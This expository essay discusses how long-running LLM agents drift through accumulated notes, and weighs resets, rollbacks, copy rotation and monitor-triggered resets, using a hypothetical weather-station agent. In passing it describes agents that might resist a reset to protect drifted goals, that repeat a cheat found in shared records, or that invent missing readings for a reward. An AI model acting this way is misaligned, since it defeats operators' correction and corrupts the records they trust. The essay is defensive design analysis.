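When the task was to build one tall tower, the two groups scored about the same. But two of the experienced agents managed only four blocks, fewer than any agent with blank notes. One weak builder's notes wrongly stated that placing blocks was unreliable and that the agent should throw them onto the tower instead. Deleting every mention of this belief made its towers significantly taller.

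Deleting true information could do as much harm. One agent's notes explained how to make extra blocks by throwing a rock, and without that passage its average fell from six towers to two. Another agent had learned to throw while jumping. Without its notes on this technique, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the highest point. But it also placed more objects there, apparently because it returned to a slower but more reliable method.

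The hourly resets did not interrupt habits that the notes supported. One agent laid out a figure on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions, each time checking its list of earlier figures so that it could make a new one. The habit was harmless, but a list of silenced alarms could sustain a worse one in the same way.

These results show that editing a few notes can repair an agent. However, Cloos and colleagues knew how the island worked and could tell which beliefs were false. They edited the notes of only three selected agents, so the results don't show how often such repairs would succeed. The island also returned to the same state every hour, so a correct note never went out of date.

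Outdated memories can leave an agent worse off than having no memory. *TEPA* (2026) describes a simulation in which the correct response eventually reverses. Agents using any of three methods of storing memories did well before the reversal but succeeded only 21.0 per cent of the time afterwards, compared with 30.9 per cent for an agent with no memory. Wiping an agent's memory exactly when conditions changed gave a success rate of 81.2 per cent. Removing only the memories that new results had contradicted gave the best rate, 95.0 per cent.

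The station would struggle to copy either remedy. Nobody would tell it when conditions had changed, and removing contradicted notes would leave a false rainfall figure in place because nothing would contradict it. Wiping everything to be safe would probably remove more than necessary, since neutral memories caused little drift in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*.

### Resetting an agent halfway through its work

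Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a mid-task reset in *LongDS-Bench*. Their agents analysed data over a series of about 33 requests, storing tables and intermediate results in a programming environment. The researchers cleared this environment once but left the conversation intact so that the agent could rebuild what it needed. They compared its accuracy on the remaining requests with that of a run without a reset.

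The reset helped slightly in tasks where the uninterrupted run got fewer than 70 per cent of those requests right, and did substantial harm in tasks where that run got more right. Xu and colleagues conclude that a reset can clear accumulated errors but also destroys good work.

That is plausible, but chance would produce some of the same pattern. An agent's accuracy varies from run to run, and the researchers grouped tasks by the same scores they used as the baseline. Tasks that scored low through bad luck would tend to improve on any second attempt, with or without a reset, and tasks that scored high through good luck would tend to get worse. A fairer test would use one uninterrupted run to group the tasks and a second as the baseline.

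Agents did worse when asked to return to an earlier version of their analysis than when asked to build or update one. This suggests that it is better to store a copy of an agent's earlier state than to ask the agent to reconstruct it.

Clearing text also has no effect on changes to the weights. *Memory Depth, Not Memory Access* (2026) describes a test for agents that write some of their experience into their weights. The experimenters remove the relevant text from the context and check whether the experience still affects how the agent pursues its goals. A lasting effect counts as success, but if the station's agent had trained itself into a bad habit, that habit could survive a nightly clearing in the same way.

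*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests estimating drift by converting the current memory and a reference record into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measuring the distance between them. A large distance could trigger a rollback. Drift in the station's notes would be hard to detect this way, because deleting the single word "frost" might barely change the distance.

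Nobody has tested a reset schedule on a language-model agent over years. The island runs lasted only 30 hours.

### Ten years of drift with monthly resets

Without a long trial, arithmetic can at least show which kinds of drift a reset schedule could control. Suppose drift is a number that starts at zero, and a reset every 30 days returns it exactly to zero.

If the agent moves one unit up or down at random each day, most of the steps cancel out. Its typical distance from zero after n days is √n, which is about 5.5 after 30 days and 60 after 3,650. If it moves one unit in the same direction every day, it reaches 3,650 over the same period without resets, but never exceeds 30 if it is reset every 30 days.

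Resets do much less if the agent's surroundings pull its behaviour towards a fixed level. For example, a reward for complete records might steadily encourage the agent to invent missing readings. If the level is 100 and the time constant is 5 days, drift after t days is

100 × (1 − e^(−t/5))

This reaches 63 after 5 days and almost 100 after 30. Its average over a 30-day cycle is 100 × [1 − (5 ÷ 30) × (1 − e^(−6))], or about 83.

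| Kind of drift | After ten years without resets | Just before a monthly reset | Average with monthly resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one unit a day | 60 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Steady, one unit a day | 3,650 | 30 | 15 |
| Pulled towards 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 83 |

Weekly resets would lower the average in the last row to 46, and daily ones to 9. Changing the reward would work better than either. If the same drift returned within days of every reset, the owner would have good reason to suspect that the agent's conditions were causing it, rather than its accumulated notes.

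The table's figures are for complete resets. In Tallam's trial, a partial restoration left about two-thirds of the shift in place. If every monthly reset did the same, steady drift would level off at 90 just before each reset, because two-thirds of 90 is 60 and the next month adds 30. That is three times the figure for complete resets, but far below 3,650.

Some changes happen all at once, like the bad habit in the earlier example, which had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting each day and never stopped by itself. If the habit were ignoring the oil alarm, an agent without resets would have it on about 73 per cent of days over the ten years. Monthly resets reduce this to about 1.5 per cent, but the chance of at least one such day is still 97 per cent, because a reset ends the habit without making it less likely to start again. Monthly resets might be good enough for rainfall records, where a few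 bad days do little harm, but a single ignored alarm could ruin the engine.

### What restoring an earlier state cannot repair

A reset brings back any fault the original agent had. For example, a station agent that misread the manual on its first day would misread it again after every full reset. In most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, a rollback would also have brought the fault back.

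A checkpoint may also be contaminated. If the station detected its bad oil-alarm note at session 2,000, twelve monthly checkpoints would reach back only to about session 1,640, long after the notes had lost the word "frost". The notes are small enough to save every night. At 20 kilobytes a night, all 3,650 files would take up 73 megabytes. Saving a checkpoint with a terabyte of weights every month over the same ten years would take 120 terabytes.

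A program with access to every version of the notes could find when the fault began. It would load an old version into a copy of the agent, simulate an oil alarm, and record whether the copy checked the gauge. It could search 2,000 sessions in about 11 tests by halving the range each time, provided the fault never disappeared once it had started. However, the program would first have to identify the oil alarm as the thing to test.

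A rollback leaves past damage in place, and it can cause new damage if the agent forgets its recent actions. An agent that adds oil on Monday and is rolled back on Tuesday to Sunday's notes might add the same amount again. The harness should record physical actions in a separate log that rollbacks can't erase, and the restored agent should read this log before it acts.

A rollback restores old notes to a station that has since changed. Notes from the second year may describe a thermometer as working, although it failed in the fourth. The results in *TEPA* suggest that restoring such notes could be worse than starting with none, because the agent would confidently follow outdated advice.

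The agent also loses whatever it learned after the checkpoint. It can relearn some of this quickly, as the networks did when they recovered from their buffers within a few thousand steps. But it can't quickly relearn how to handle a storm that comes once in five years. Relearning can also be dangerous. Kim and colleagues' robots had to enter hazards again to relearn where the hazards were, and the station has only one engine to learn on.

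### Choosing what to restore

A full reset is the only option that removes every change the agent has acquired, including those nobody has identified. It is also the most disruptive option, and the disruption grows as the station changes from its original condition. It makes sense mainly as a last resort, when the notes have become so unreliable that having none would be safer.

If the fault is easy to locate, a partial reset can remove it and leave the rest of the agent's knowledge intact, as when Cloos and colleagues removed one false note. Other notes may still contain the same advice, so they deleted every mention of the belief. But an automatic search for "oil alarm" could miss an entry that said "no need to stop the engine for the red light".

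Rollback suits a fault that began at a known time. An operator could undo a bad edit made last night and lose only a day's learning. For slow drift, the operator would have to choose between a recent checkpoint that contains most of the drift and an old one that lacks most of the learning.

Rotating among copies of the agent could keep the station running while one copy starts afresh. One copy would do the work while another, with blank notes, spent a month studying the raw instrument records and writing its own notes. If the second copy passed a set of tests, it would take over, and the harness would clear the first copy's notes. This plan adapts a scheme by Maheshwari and colleagues, who did not test it on an agent with frozen weights.

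The new copy would need to avoid reading the old copy's conclusions, because Vaid's agents often repeated a cheat that they found in a shared record. Even the raw records would reflect the old copy's choices. If the old copy had stopped checking the oil, the new copy would have no gauge readings to study. Running both copies would use more power, and any fault in their shared weights would affect both.

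### Who triggers a reset

In most of these experiments, a researcher chose when to reset or set a fixed interval in advance. Maheshwari and colleagues leave automatic timing to future work. At the station, a timer, a monitor or the agent itself could trigger the reset.

An agent is a poor choice to decide whether it should be reset, because drift may have affected its judgement. An agent whose notes include an instruction to ignore an oil alarm has no reason to think anything is wrong. Omohundro argues that AI systems will tend to protect their goals from change, which implies that an agent whose goals had drifted might try to prevent a reset that would change them back. The agent could still usefully request a rollback, as long as it could not block one.

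Resetting an agent on a timer requires no judgement and is hard to manipulate, but it resets healthy agents as often as faulty ones. An unnecessary reset loses almost nothing if it clears only the context, but it does serious damage if it erases notes that took years to write.

A monitor can wait for evidence before resetting an agent, but the evidence must be strong if a reset harms a good state more than it helps a bad one. Suppose a reset adds 5 points to the accuracy of an agent in a bad state and takes 20 from one in a good state. The reset is then worthwhile only if the chance of a bad state is above 80 per cent. The positive inspection in the earlier example raised that chance only to 69 per cent, but a positive result from a second, independent test would raise it to 95 per cent. The threshold would be much lower if a bad state could destroy the engine.

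The station could combine these triggers. A timer would clear the context every night and start each rotation. A monitor on a separate computer would roll back the notes only after the agent had failed two different tests. It would first try the older notes on a copy of the agent.

Repeated rollbacks would also need a limit. If the fault lay in the original agent or a broken sensor, the agent would keep failing the tests, and the monitor could restore the same state every day for years. The Deep Impact spacecraft may have ended in such a loop. After a few failed rollbacks, the monitor could switch the station to the minimal routine suggested earlier as a substitute for safe mode.
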